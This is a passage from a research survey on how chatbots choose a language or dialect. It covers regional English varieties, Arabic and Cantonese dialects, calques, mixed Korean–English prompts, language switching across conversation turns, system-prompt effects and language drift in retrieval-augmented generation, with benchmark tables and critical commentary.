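| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

Asking for British English made a large difference in the bigger models and very little in the small ones, which may be worse at following instructions. American answers to the neutral prompt are not errors, since nothing in it implied a British reader. They also seem to reflect the mix of available text without exaggerating it. By the same measure, the pretraining collections were 72% to 80% American, although these are not necessarily the collections the ten models learned from.

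DiAlign labels every answer, even one with no distinctively regional words, so the 45% American share that remains under the British prompt does not mean that 45% of GPT-4o's answers contained American spellings. The models in the table are also long out of date.

### Other varieties of English

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied more recent models and less prestigious varieties. They wrote the same requests in Standard American English and several other varieties, and on 2 October 2026 they sent 100 requests in each variety to five commercial chatbots. They then measured how much the replies changed with the variety of the request, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means that the replies to two versions of a request differed as much as the versions did, and 0 means that the replies did not differ.

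| Model | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

These figures are not shares of replies, but they show clear differences. None of the five chatbots noticeably adopted African American English, while all of them adapted to Nigerian Pidgin, Kimi most of all. A general preference for the variety with the most text would not predict this difference. Perhaps the models treat Pidgin as a separate language and reply in it as they ordinarily reply in the user's language. However, the requests were standard sentences altered by rules, and real users' writing might get different results.

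Kou and colleagues also tested open models at successive stages of training. In OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.058 after training on preferences. Post-training therefore reduced matching in general, but the pretrained model already hardly matched African American English, scoring only about 0.02 even when it was continuing the user's text.

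### Whether models can write the dialect

A model that never answers in a dialect may be unable to write it, or may be able to write it but default to the standard variety. Robinson and colleagues argue for the second explanation in Arabic. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic rated replies by GPT-4o and Command R+ as fluent and responsive to the request, but mostly in the wrong variety. The more dialectal replies were no less fluent. Adding five worked examples to the prompt also raised Command R+'s dialect scores, which would be unlikely if it could not write the dialects.

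Their translation results are weaker evidence. Models scored higher when translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect, and the researchers take this as a sign that models understand dialects better than they write them. But scores based on overlap with a reference translation are hard to compare across target languages, and Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling, so a good translation into dialect can score badly.

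OLMo 2 7B shows the same gap between ability and default in African American English. When Kou and colleagues told the model to reply in that dialect, it used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 0.9% by default. The model can therefore produce these features, but the rates don't show whether it uses them well.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models favour Modern Standard Arabic over dialects, because much of the Arabic data used in post-training is in the formal standard. The pretrained Command R+ wrote more dialect than the post-trained version, but it repeated parts of the prompt and was much less fluent. A small amount of further training can change the default. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model fine-tuned on 5,466 Saudi instruction-and-reply pairs wrote 84.2% of its replies in Saudi dialect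 and 6.2% in Modern Standard Arabic.

For Cantonese, inability probably explains more. Models understand the language fairly well. In *HKCanto-Eval* (2025), the stronger models scored an average of 7.46 percentage points lower on a multiple-choice test when the questions were in Cantonese, and machine translation errors may account for part of that drop. But Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *CantoneseLLM v2* that no open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, produces colloquial Cantonese. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but thirteen years of a large public web archive yielded only 477,298 distinct documents in the language.

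Even so, Alibaba's unmodified Qwen3 30B wrote its thinking trace in Cantonese on one arithmetic problem. Cheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, and later used rewards that fell to zero if the output was mainly in the wrong script. Both models can now reason and answer in Cantonese.

A model may also write a variety well but fail to recognise it when the user writes it. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations. The best models were right only about 70% of the time. No model reached 40% on Canadian English, which the models often mistook for American English.

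### When a standard reply is reasonable

If a user names a variety and gets another, the reply is wrong, but when the user merely writes in a dialect, the right variety depends partly on the kind of text. People in Hong Kong use a written Chinese close to Mandarin in formal settings. Arabic speakers write official letters in Modern Standard Arabic, so someone who asks in Egyptian Arabic for a job application wants the letter in the standard variety. Some prompts in *AL-QASIDA* contain encyclopedia sentences, and a standard reply to these might also be natural, so low dialect scores may overstate the number of real failures.

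But this argument does not cover ordinary conversation. Robinson and colleagues note that a formal answer to a chatty message sounds unnatural, and that Arabic speakers with little schooling may not read standard Arabic well. In Hong Kong, the written norm comes partly from a long-standing stigma against written Cantonese as vulgar, according to Cheng and colleagues, and a model that follows this norm helps to maintain it.

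Copying the user's dialect too closely also has risks. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to mark which features in an atlas of English dialect grammar a chatbot should use. The linguists rejected up to 90% of the features, depending on the dialect. Some rejected features were archaic. Others were common in speech but unsuitable for a chatbot's writing, such as the "like" in "I am, like, really tired".

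Kou and colleagues saw the risk when they trained a small model to prefer dialect replies. In one of four runs, its Singlish replies used dialect features at more than nine times the user's rate. In all four, the model also used dialect in replies to people who had written in Standard English. Spelling and everyday vocabulary are probably the safest things to match, since a British reader is unlikely to see "colour" as a caricature.

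### English constructions in other languages

A reply in the right language and variety can still sound like a translation from English. The French for "I play the cello" is "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". Copying the English construction gives "Je joue le violoncelle", which is wrong in French. Linguists call such a literal translation a calque.

In November 2026, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues published a test for this in *I play of the cello*. Their dataset, CALQUE, has 5,583 sentence pairs in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. Both sentences in a pair have the same meaning, but one uses the language's own construction and the other uses one carried over from another language. The pairs cover body parts, everyday activities and sensory experience. Native speakers confirmed which sentence was more natural.

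The models did not write anything. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave the two sentences, using the score

SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log p₀(S)] / |S|,

where p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, p₀(S) is the probability based only on how common its individual words are, and |S| is its length. The correction prevents a sentence from losing merely because it is longer or has rarer words. A model failed on a pair if the carried-over construction scored higher.

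Nakai and colleagues classed 28 of the 39 models as English-centric, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These models usually preferred the native construction in English but were much less consistent in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. The other 11, such as the Japanese-focused Swallow, preferred native constructions more strongly in their focus languages than in other non-English languages. Both groups generally failed least often in English. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

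English-centric models also tended to find the same pairs difficult. The rank correlations between their preferences were about 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between English-centric models and the others. This suggests that the mix of languages in training matters more than a model's size or design.

The researchers also ran a comparison entirely in Japanese, because English might simply be easier to judge. Models had more trouble rejecting constructions carried over from English than those from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese. This is the study's best evidence for a specifically English influence.

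The researchers' choice of constructions probably exaggerates the effect. They started from mistakes that English speakers make when learning the other six languages, and prioritised those that a multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, often failed to recognise as mistakes. They did not search for difficult cases in English in the same way, so the test was likely to be harder in the other languages. The results also cannot show where the preference comes from. Training data contains a lot of text translated from English, and a model may have learned "Je joue le violoncelle" from bad French on the web without transferring anything from English itself.

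## Prompts and conversations that mix languages

In the earlier tests, models that left the expected language mostly switched to English. When a prompt mixes English with another language, models often make the opposite error and answer in the other language when the user would want English. Several models from late 2025 did this so often that a general bias toward the language with the most training data cannot explain how they choose a reply language.

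### The OLA benchmark

In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that mix Korean and English and leave the reply language unstated, as most real prompts of this kind do. Some mix the languages within a sentence, such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". English is the matrix language, so the expected reply is in English. Others are Korean sentences with English nouns, which call for a reply in Korean.

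The researchers started with 299 ordinary prompts in one language, some from the Language Confusion Benchmark and some from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o then replaced some of the nouns with their equivalents in the other language. When prompts in a pilot asked for a piece of writing, people's expectations depended on whether the word "essay" itself was in English or Korean, so the researchers turned those requests into questions.

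In the rest of the benchmark, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. The expected response language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for an explanation of an English passage presumably wants it in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for a more formal version of an English email wants the new version in English.

The annotators were three native English speakers and three native Korean speakers, all with at least a basic knowledge of the other language. They imagined that they had written the prompt and chose whether they would expect a reply in English, Korean or either. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two annotators agreed, which left 258 English sentences with Korean nouns and 279 Korean sentences with English nouns. For the prompts with a separate text, the annotators judged 111 combinations of instruction and languages.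 The researchers used each combination with five texts, and placed the instruction before the text in one version and after it in another.

The scoring is more lenient than the Language Confusion Benchmark's. Software identifies the language of each sentence, and a reply passes if most of its sentences are in the expected language. An English answer can therefore repeat a Korean term from the question and still pass. For rewriting tasks, GPT-4o first separates out remarks such as "Here is the revised draft".

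Oh and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, OLMo 3.1 and EXAONE 4, from the Korean company LG. Language fidelity, which the paper calls the response-level pass rate, ranged from 60.9% to 85.8% on the mixed sentences and from 57.9% to 68.0% on instructions with a separate text. All five models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the reply language, so they could write both languages well enough but often chose the wrong one when the prompt didn't specify it.

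These averages are less impressive than they look, because a model that answered every mixed sentence in Korean would score 50%. Gemini's 60.9% averages about 100% on sentences with Korean grammar and 21.7% on those with English grammar. The researchers also made Chinese and Indonesian versions of the mixed sentences. The table shows how often each model answered in English when English supplied the grammar.

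| Model | English with Korean nouns | English with Chinese nouns | English with Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives Korean figures about two to four points lower, apparently from a slightly different set of prompts. When English nouns were instead placed in a sentence of the other language, fidelity was at least 97% in Korean and at least 88% in Indonesian. In Chinese it was also above 97%, except for EXAONE at 74%. English has far more training text than Korean or Indonesian, so these models were moving toward the language with less data.

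The Chinese and Indonesian results, including GPT-5.1's 8.8%, have weaker support than the Korean ones. The researchers checked that English supplied the grammar of those sentences but did not ask annotators which reply language they would expect. Even some of the Korean prompts are not very natural. One asks what a man might feel "in an 낯선 도시" ("unfamiliar city"), an odd phrase for a bilingual person to leave in Korean.

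### Why the replies leave English

Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language examples in the training data may usually have non-English replies. One plausible reason is that English terms are common in everyday Korean and Chinese, so an English word in a message is weak evidence of the writer's language. Hardly anyone types Chinese characters without being able to read Chinese. A model could therefore learn that a message mixing English and Chinese probably comes from a Chinese speaker, and reply in Chinese. This would be a sensible guess about the writer, but for Korean at least, the annotators wanted a reply in the language of the sentence.

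Developers may also have overcorrected an earlier problem, in which models such as Llama 3 replied in English to users of other languages. Training a model to stop doing this could also teach it to reply in a language other than English whenever a prompt contains any non-English text. *OLA* compared models before and after post-training and found that preference training shifted replies toward Korean, which fits this explanation.

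When the models replied to English sentences in the wrong language, they usually wrote in Korean from the start and rarely switched to English partway through. In one exception, GPT-5.1 began its answer to a question about artificial intelligence in medicine and finance with one English sentence, then continued in Korean.

Korean sentences with English nouns caused smaller errors. The replies were in Korean, but on average 5.4% had a sentence in an unrelated third language and 2.5% had stray characters from one. For instance, OLMo wrote part of the word "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters in a Korean sentence. Some replies spelled the English word "mindfulness" in Korean letters, although Korean has its own word for it.

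### Script and the last word

The researchers looked for cues that predicted the reply language, using only the English sentences with Korean nouns because the models answered nearly all of the Korean sentences in Korean. The models replied in English more often as the share of Latin letters in the prompt rose, and in Korean more often as the share of Korean letters rose. They were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, even when that word belonged to a short inserted phrase. The language of the first word had no comparable effect.

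These are correlations, and the two cues overlap because a prompt that ends in Korean probably contains more Korean overall. The share of each script also cannot explain the Indonesian results, since Indonesian and English both use Latin letters, but the share of words in each language might explain them.

Word order may explain part of the difference between English and Korean sentences, but not all of it. An English question often ends with a noun, so replacing its nouns with Korean ones often makes the last word Korean, as in the question about warm-up sets. Korean sentences normally end with a verb, and the researchers replaced only nouns, so the last word almost always stayed Korean. If models followed the last word, they would do well on the Korean sentences and badly on many of the English ones, even if they preferred neither language. But Chinese and Indonesian, like English, usually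 put the object after the verb, so an inserted English noun can easily come last. Most models still answered those sentences in Chinese or Indonesian more than 90% of the time.

A model that follows such cues may still register a sentence's grammar but give it too little weight when choosing a reply language. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared ten open models' internal representations of mixed-language questions with those of the same questions in a single language. On average, the mixed questions were closer to the language that supplied the grammar. But when the researchers kept the words and changed only their order, the language of the words determined which language a question was closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer it was.

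### Asking the model to choose a language first

Asking models to think about which language to use did not consistently help, though it should have if they were choosing carelessly. Oh and colleagues told each model to decide which language to respond in, explain the decision briefly and then answer. On the mixed sentences, most models did substantially worse than without this step, although Gemini improved. On instructions with a separate text, most models improved when English was the expected language and got worse when Korean was, while GPT-5.1 did the opposite.

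On average, over 92% of replies were in the language the model had just chosen, although one of the five models followed its choice only 59% of the time on Korean sentences. The errors therefore came mainly from choosing the wrong language. The extra step gave the models more time to apply a criterion for choosing the language, but most of them did not have a reliable one.

### Switching languages during a conversation

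People also switch languages between messages, writing each message entirely in one language. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested this with 182 conversations from MultiChallenge, an existing English benchmark. Each conversation has 3 to 19 turns and ends with a question that depends on something earlier. In one, the user asks for theories about social problems in at most four words each, and later asks a follow-up question to which the same limit applies.

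The researchers translated the conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic with Google Translate, and GPT-4o-mini then corrected about 18% of the turns. They ran each conversation entirely in English, entirely in the translated language, and in each language with only the last question in the other. Another model judged whether the reply was in the language of the last question. The table gives the average fidelity across the four languages.

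| Model | Switch from English to another language | Switch back to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

All five models usually switched languages when the user switched away from English, but only GPT-5 reliably switched back when the user returned to English. Command R+ almost never did, although the same version nearly always answered in the right language on the Language Confusion Benchmark when the prompt implied which language to use. A test with one message per conversation could not have detected this failure to switch back.

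The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are also very different, although the models are only about three months apart. GPT-5 nearly always returned to English when the whole last message was in English. GPT-5.1 seldom answered in English when the message was an English sentence with a few Chinese nouns. The studies tested different versions, but both results would occur if the models looked only at the latest message and replied in another language whenever any of the message was in that language.

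Longer conversations made some models less likely to return to English. Gemini's fidelity fell from 82.4% in conversations of 3 to 5 turns to 60.9% in those of 11 or more, while GPT-5's hardly changed. DeepSeek's fidelity depended more on which language came before the return to English, at about 42% after German or Spanish and 60% to 64% after Chinese or Arabic. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model was also least likely to follow a switch from English when the new language was Chinese (73.1%).

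### Staying in one language or preferring it

Kim and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ "context-anchoring", meaning that they keep to a conversation's established language, but the figures in the table do not fit this description well. Such a model would stay in English when an English-speaking user switched to Arabic or German, but Claude left English 96% of the time. It seems to have preferred the other language to English, regardless of which came last.

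They also tested switches between non-English languages on two models, again changing the language only in the last question. The results suggest the same conclusion.

| Switch | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to German | 96.2% | 64.3% |
| German to Chinese | 97.3% | 35.2% |
| Spanish to Arabic | 96.2% | 81.3% |
| Arabic to Spanish | 98.4% | 19.2% |

The judging model recorded only whether a reply was in the new language. If the other replies stayed in the old language, as seems likely, Claude answered in German about 64% of the time when German came last and 65% when Chinese came last. It answered in Arabic about 81% of the time in either order. The reply language therefore depended on which two languages the conversation contained, and their order made almost no difference.

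This resembles the result for mixed sentences in *OLA*, where most models also favoured the non-English language. Four language switches are too few to show that models generally prefer whichever language has less data. But Spanish has much more text on the web than Arabic, so a preference for high-resource languages would have produced the opposite result for that pair.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers describe a similar asymmetry in one of the company's speech models. One reports that the model followed a switch from English to German and then answered an English question in German. Another says it always followed a switch into Spanish but almost never returned to English unless asked. These are anecdotes about an older model, and the second developer's application opened with a Spanish greeting. But they show that the pattern can occur in live conversations, whereas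 Kim and colleagues supplied the whole history in advance, including the assistant's earlier replies.

Each test with a prepared history ended with Claude's reply to the first message in the new language, so the results do not show whether Claude would have returned to English after a second or third English message.

### Effects on the answer itself

Answering in an unexpected language did not generally make the answers worse. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o check each reply against the requirements of the task, such as the four-word limit. Claude's replies met them in 48.5% of conversations held entirely in a non-English language and in 49.9% of those that switched back to English. The figures were 70.1% and 70.4% for Gemini, and 11.3% and 11.4% for Command R+. Claude evidently understood the English questions it answered in Arabic or German.

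GPT-5, which followed the switch, had the largest drop, from 58.7% to 52.5%. Repeated runs of the same test varied by up to about three points, so the drop may be partly due to chance. For DeepSeek, the language of the conversation mattered more than the switch. It fell by less than three points after a switch to English, but was about ten points worse in non-English conversations than in English ones (40.3% against 50.0%).

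Mixing languages within a sentence had a clearer effect on accuracy in the study by Park and colleagues, which scored answers to factual questions from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers. The ten models averaged 14.8 on English questions, 11.3 on English questions with words from another language, 8.7 on questions in the other language with English words, and 6.7 on questions fully translated into the other language. The scores are low because the questions were very difficult and most of the models were small or older.

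### What a system prompt can change

Developers can give a chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. Both *OLA* and the study by Kim and colleagues tried to correct the choice of language this way, with very different results.

In a detailed set of rules, Oh and colleagues instructed the model to identify which language supplied the grammar of a mixed sentence and to reply only in that language. A longer version added worked examples. The table shows fidelity on English sentences with Korean nouns.

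| Model | No rules | Rules | Rules and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| EXAONE 4 32B | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rules almost solved the problem for Gemini, but they took Qwen from the best of the five models to by far the worst. The examples helped GPT-5.1 little, and it ended below its starting point. When the instructions were in Korean and the text was in English, most changes were smaller, though OLMo fell from 77.8% to 55.1% with the rules alone.

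Kim and colleagues gave the models a one-sentence instruction to always respond in the language of the user's most recent message. After a switch back to English, GPT-5's score went from 95.1% to 94.0% with the instruction, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7.7% to 7.1% and Command R+'s from 0.8% to 0.7%. GPT-5 had almost no room to improve, so the evidence that the instruction failed comes from the other two models. Claude's result is still surprising, because it could identify the language of an English question and had a plain instruction to use it.

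The two studies don't show whether system prompts work in general. Gemini responded best to the rules in *OLA*, but Kim and colleagues did not try their instruction on it, and Oh and colleagues did not test Claude or Command R+. The instructions also differ in that applying the rules in *OLA* requires some grammatical analysis, while following the one-sentence instruction requires only attention to the last message.

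Both kinds of instruction leave the model to work out the language. Naming the language is more dependable, judging by the near-perfect results in *OLA* when the prompt did so. Anthropic's documentation for Claude recommends that developers state the target language in the system prompt, for example "Always respond in French". That suits a product with one language, but a product for people who switch languages would need to detect the language of each message and update the instruction. One developer did this and reported, without measurements, in another OpenAI forum thread, *Model ignores user language*, that the model still mostly answered in its default language.

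### Error or policy

Users may want a chatbot to keep to the language of the conversation even when one message is in another. Someone chatting in German might paste in an English error message, or ask one question in English because the technical terms come more easily, without wanting the whole conversation to switch to English. Kim and colleagues argue that the right reply depends on whether the user switched deliberately, and they treat the differences between models as design choices. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude infers the reply language from the conversation, which implies that the latest message need not decide it.

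This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but a weaker one of what Claude Opus 4.5 did. A policy of continuity would apply to English conversations too, but Claude abandoned English as soon as the user wrote in another language. Its behaviour would make more sense as a guess that a person who uses both English and Arabic is more comfortable in Arabic. That guess is often right, but it is wrong for an English speaker learning Arabic, who can then return to English only by explicitly asking.

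The system-prompt result is harder to defend. A default is useful when nobody has specified a language, but once a developer has told the model to use the language of the latest message, continuing in another language is an error under any of these policies. For mixed sentences, the Korean–English annotators also agreed on the expected language in most cases, which makes replies in a different language harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

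How people switch languages matters when choosing a model's default language. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). Each student had two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, one about university and one about local food and culture. Only 13 of their 479 messages mixed languages. Students more often switched languages between messages, and in the conversations about culture they often switched between English and Papiamentu in both directions.

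Bush and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should identify the language of every new message, because fixing the language early would commit users to a choice they had not made. Their results support this for people who switch as these students did. The results also suggest that, at least in this group, switching languages between messages may be more typical than mixing them within a sentence, as in *OLA*. But the chatbot opened every conversation in English and the students knew they were in a study, and both could have affected how they wrote.

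### Low-resource languages

Korean, Chinese, German, Spanish and Arabic all have large amounts of text online, and even Indonesian has much more than the lowest-resource languages. A model may be unable to follow a switch to a low-resource language. The chatbots in Curaçao and Aruba had an explicit instruction to reply entirely in the language of the latest message. But when one student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, the chatbot answered in Spanish, a related language with far more training text. The student switched to English to tell it to speak Papiamentu. In another conversation, the chatbot replied in Dutch to an English message.

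Bush and colleagues do not report how often the chatbots used the wrong language. They counted only the times a student switched after a mismatch, which were rare. That count would leave out any student who tolerated a Spanish reply.

Models can also drift into the wrong language during long conversations when nobody intends to switch. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested agents that use software tools while talking to a simulated user in low-resource Southeast Asian languages. The agents used the wrong language more often later in the conversation. The simulated user, also a language model, made the same kind of error, so each may have drawn the other further from the expected language. There was almost no drift when the conversation was in English and only the tool descriptions were in the local language.

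## Retrieved documents, conflicting sources and AI judges

A prompt can mix languages even when the user writes in only one. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model may receive a question in Chinese along with several pages of English, because the best sources the search found were in English. These documents can affect both the language of the reply and which sources its facts come from.

### Documents that change the reply language

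In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) isolated the first effect by varying only the language of the documents. They took 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and from DuReader, a collection from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4o translated everything into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and people checked the translations. The model always received passages that contained the answer, so a failed search could not affect the results.

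The study, published in November 2025, tested Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The question, the instructions and four worked examples were all in the expected language, and the prompt told the model to answer in that language. Only the passages were sometimes in another language. The table shows Llama's language fidelity on HotpotQA.

| Expected language | Chinese documents | Arabic documents | Russian documents | English documents |
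|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.0% | 77.7% | 79.5% | 68.4% |
| Arabic | 88.4% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| Russian | 85.1% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 80.2% |
| English | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Changing the documents from Chinese to English cut fidelity on Chinese questions from 92.0% to 68.4%, while replies to English questions stayed in English whatever language the documents were in. Even Qwen2.5, which has a Chinese developer, reached a fidelity of only 78.0% on Chinese questions with English documents.

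On HotpotQA, English documents reduced fidelity the most, but they did not do so on every dataset. On DuReader, Llama's fidelity in Chinese was slightly lower with Russian documents (83.1%) than with English ones (84.2%). On MuSiQue, its fidelity in Arabic was about 90% with documents in any of the three other languages.

The worked examples made the problem worse, even though they were in the expected language. Without them, Llama's fidelity in Chinese fell only from 98.1% to 88.3% when the documents changed to English. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to reason for longer, which gave it more opportunities to switch languages. The examples also improved the answers, so a developer might well keep them.

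When a reply was not in the expected language, it was usually in English, even if nothing in the prompt was. On MuSiQue, English made up more than 90% of Llama's wrong-language replies for some combinations of Russian with Chinese or Arabic. On DuReader, however, with both question and documents in Arabic, only 32.3% of Llama's wrong-language replies were in English. That is about ten replies out of thirty, because its fidelity there was 97.0%. For Qwen, the share was 24.4% with one combination of Arabic and Russian.

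Models can also fall back on the language of the document. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave models a question with a single passage and counted answers that were correct but in the passage's language as a separate kind of error. Whether a model falls back on the passage's language or on English may depend on the task. A model that copies a short phrase from a passage will naturally copy its language too, while a model that reasons through several steps has more opportunity to switch to English.

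### Whether the drifted answers were correct

Li and colleagues argue that the models understood the documents and merely failed to keep to the expected language. To test this, they translated the wrong-language replies back and compared them with the reference answers again using ROUGE, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1.

| Expected language (Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA) | Documents in the same language | English documents | English documents, replies translated back |
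|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.341 | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| Arabic | 0.366 | 0.294 | 0.331 |
| Russian | 0.373 | 0.333 | 0.388 |

Translation raised scores in all three languages, so many of the drifted answers must have been at least partly right. It recovered the whole loss in Russian but only about half in Chinese and Arabic. This suggests that English documents also made the answers themselves worse in those two languages, although some of the remaining gap could come from translated names that no longer matched the reference.

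GPT-4o also judged whether answers matched the reference in meaning, regardless of language. With English documents, 54.7% of Llama's answers to Chinese questions and 62.8% of its answers to Russian questions matched. These rates show that the model often understood the task, but without a comparable rate for documents in the question's own language, they don't show whether it understood English documents equally well.

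Many of the drifted replies may not have been serious failures. When Li and colleagues sorted them by type, roughly 55% to 74% were differences in how a name was written. One HotpotQA question asks whether Laura Esquivel or Howard Fast wrote under the pen name Walter Ericson. The Chinese version leaves all three names in Latin letters, but the reference answer gives Fast's name in Chinese characters. A model that answers "Howard Fast" uses the question's spelling, and few Chinese readers would object. The Russian and Arabic versions write the names in their own scripts, which may be one reason why fidelity fell furthest in Chinese.

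A further 17% to 31% of the drifted replies answered a slightly different question or gave the wrong level of detail, and translation would not correct these errors.

The paper describes the typical failure as gradual, with reasoning that starts in the expected language and moves into English. The breakdown by reply length offers little support for this. For Chinese questions with English documents, fidelity was 68.5% both in replies under 50 tokens and in replies of 100 to 150 tokens. If the risk built up steadily, fidelity should have been lower in the longer replies.

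### What two small models can establish

Only the documents' language changed, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents' language caused the drift in these two models. It doesn't show how often current products drift in the same way. Both models are small and date from 2024, and Llama 3 was unusually likely to answer in English even without documents, as the Language Confusion Benchmark showed for the 70B version.

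Other studies found effects in the same direction. In *XRAG* (2025), models that received English documents sometimes answered German and Chinese questions in English. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) reports that models failed to answer in the expected language more often when the documents were in several languages, especially if the user's language was low-resource. *MLAIRE* (2026) replaced an English passage with one of the same meaning in the language of the question. Answers became more accurate and much more likely to be in the user's language.

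All of these results predate the models of autumn 2026, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Developers can partly control the effect. Translating the documents first would remove the mismatch, and Li and colleagues reduced the drift by lowering the scores of tokens from other languages.

### Which documents the search finds

A model can only use the documents that the search returns. Multilingual search usually turns the question and each document into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Several earlier studies found that such systems favour English, partly because translating a question into English before searching often gives better answers.

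Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* that much of this preference comes from the tests. They looked for the Wikipedia pages that contained the answers to about 2,700 questions from a standard multilingual collection. English Wikipedia accounted for 73% of these pages, and none of the six other languages they list had more than 1.4%. With Korean questions, the right passage was among the top 50 results 15.6% of the time. Translating the questions into English raised this to 24.8%, and raised Qwen3-235B's answer score from 40.1 to 54.6. A search system with no language preference would show a similar gain if most of the answers were in English.

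To separate preference from availability, the researchers used a regression to predict each system's apparent preference from the amount of text in each language, the location of the answers and the region each question concerned. They treated whatever the regression could not explain as the real preference. For Portuguese questions, the raw scores favoured English documents over Portuguese ones (47.2 against 39.8), but the corrected scores favoured Portuguese (46.1 against 40.6).

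They conclude that search systems fundamentally prefer documents in the language of the question, but their figures only partly support this. After the correction, documents in the question's language came first for four of the eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. The English advantage shrank a great deal, but English documents still came slightly ahead for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese documents did for Korean ones.

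### Whose facts reach the answer

To avoid uneven sources, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, wrote 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Because the events were fictional, models could not know about them from training, and safety rules about real conflicts could not affect the answers. Each subject had two versions with different facts or opinions. For example, the festival's planet is full of minions in one version and full of wonders in the other.

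They first tested eight embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. The documents were spread evenly over five languages, so a search that ignored language would return about 20% in that language. This agrees with the same-language preference that Park and colleagues describe, here in a collection where English documents did not outnumber the others.

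They then skipped the search and gave language models two documents directly, one from each version. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Cohere's Aya 23, all long out of date. Overall, 42% of answers came from a document in the question's language and 29.6% from one in another language. Another 8.6% drew on both documents, and 19.8% matched neither.

The size of the preference depended on the question.

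| Type of question | From the document in the question's language | From the document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ("tell me everything about the festival") | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| About a fact on which the documents disagree | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Neutral question about opinions on the war | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| About a fact that only one document contains | 41.5% | 39.9% |

When only one document had the answer, the models used it almost as readily in a foreign language as in the user's own, so they could evidently read both. The preference appeared when either document could answer the question. In those cases, the user had no sign that another account existed.

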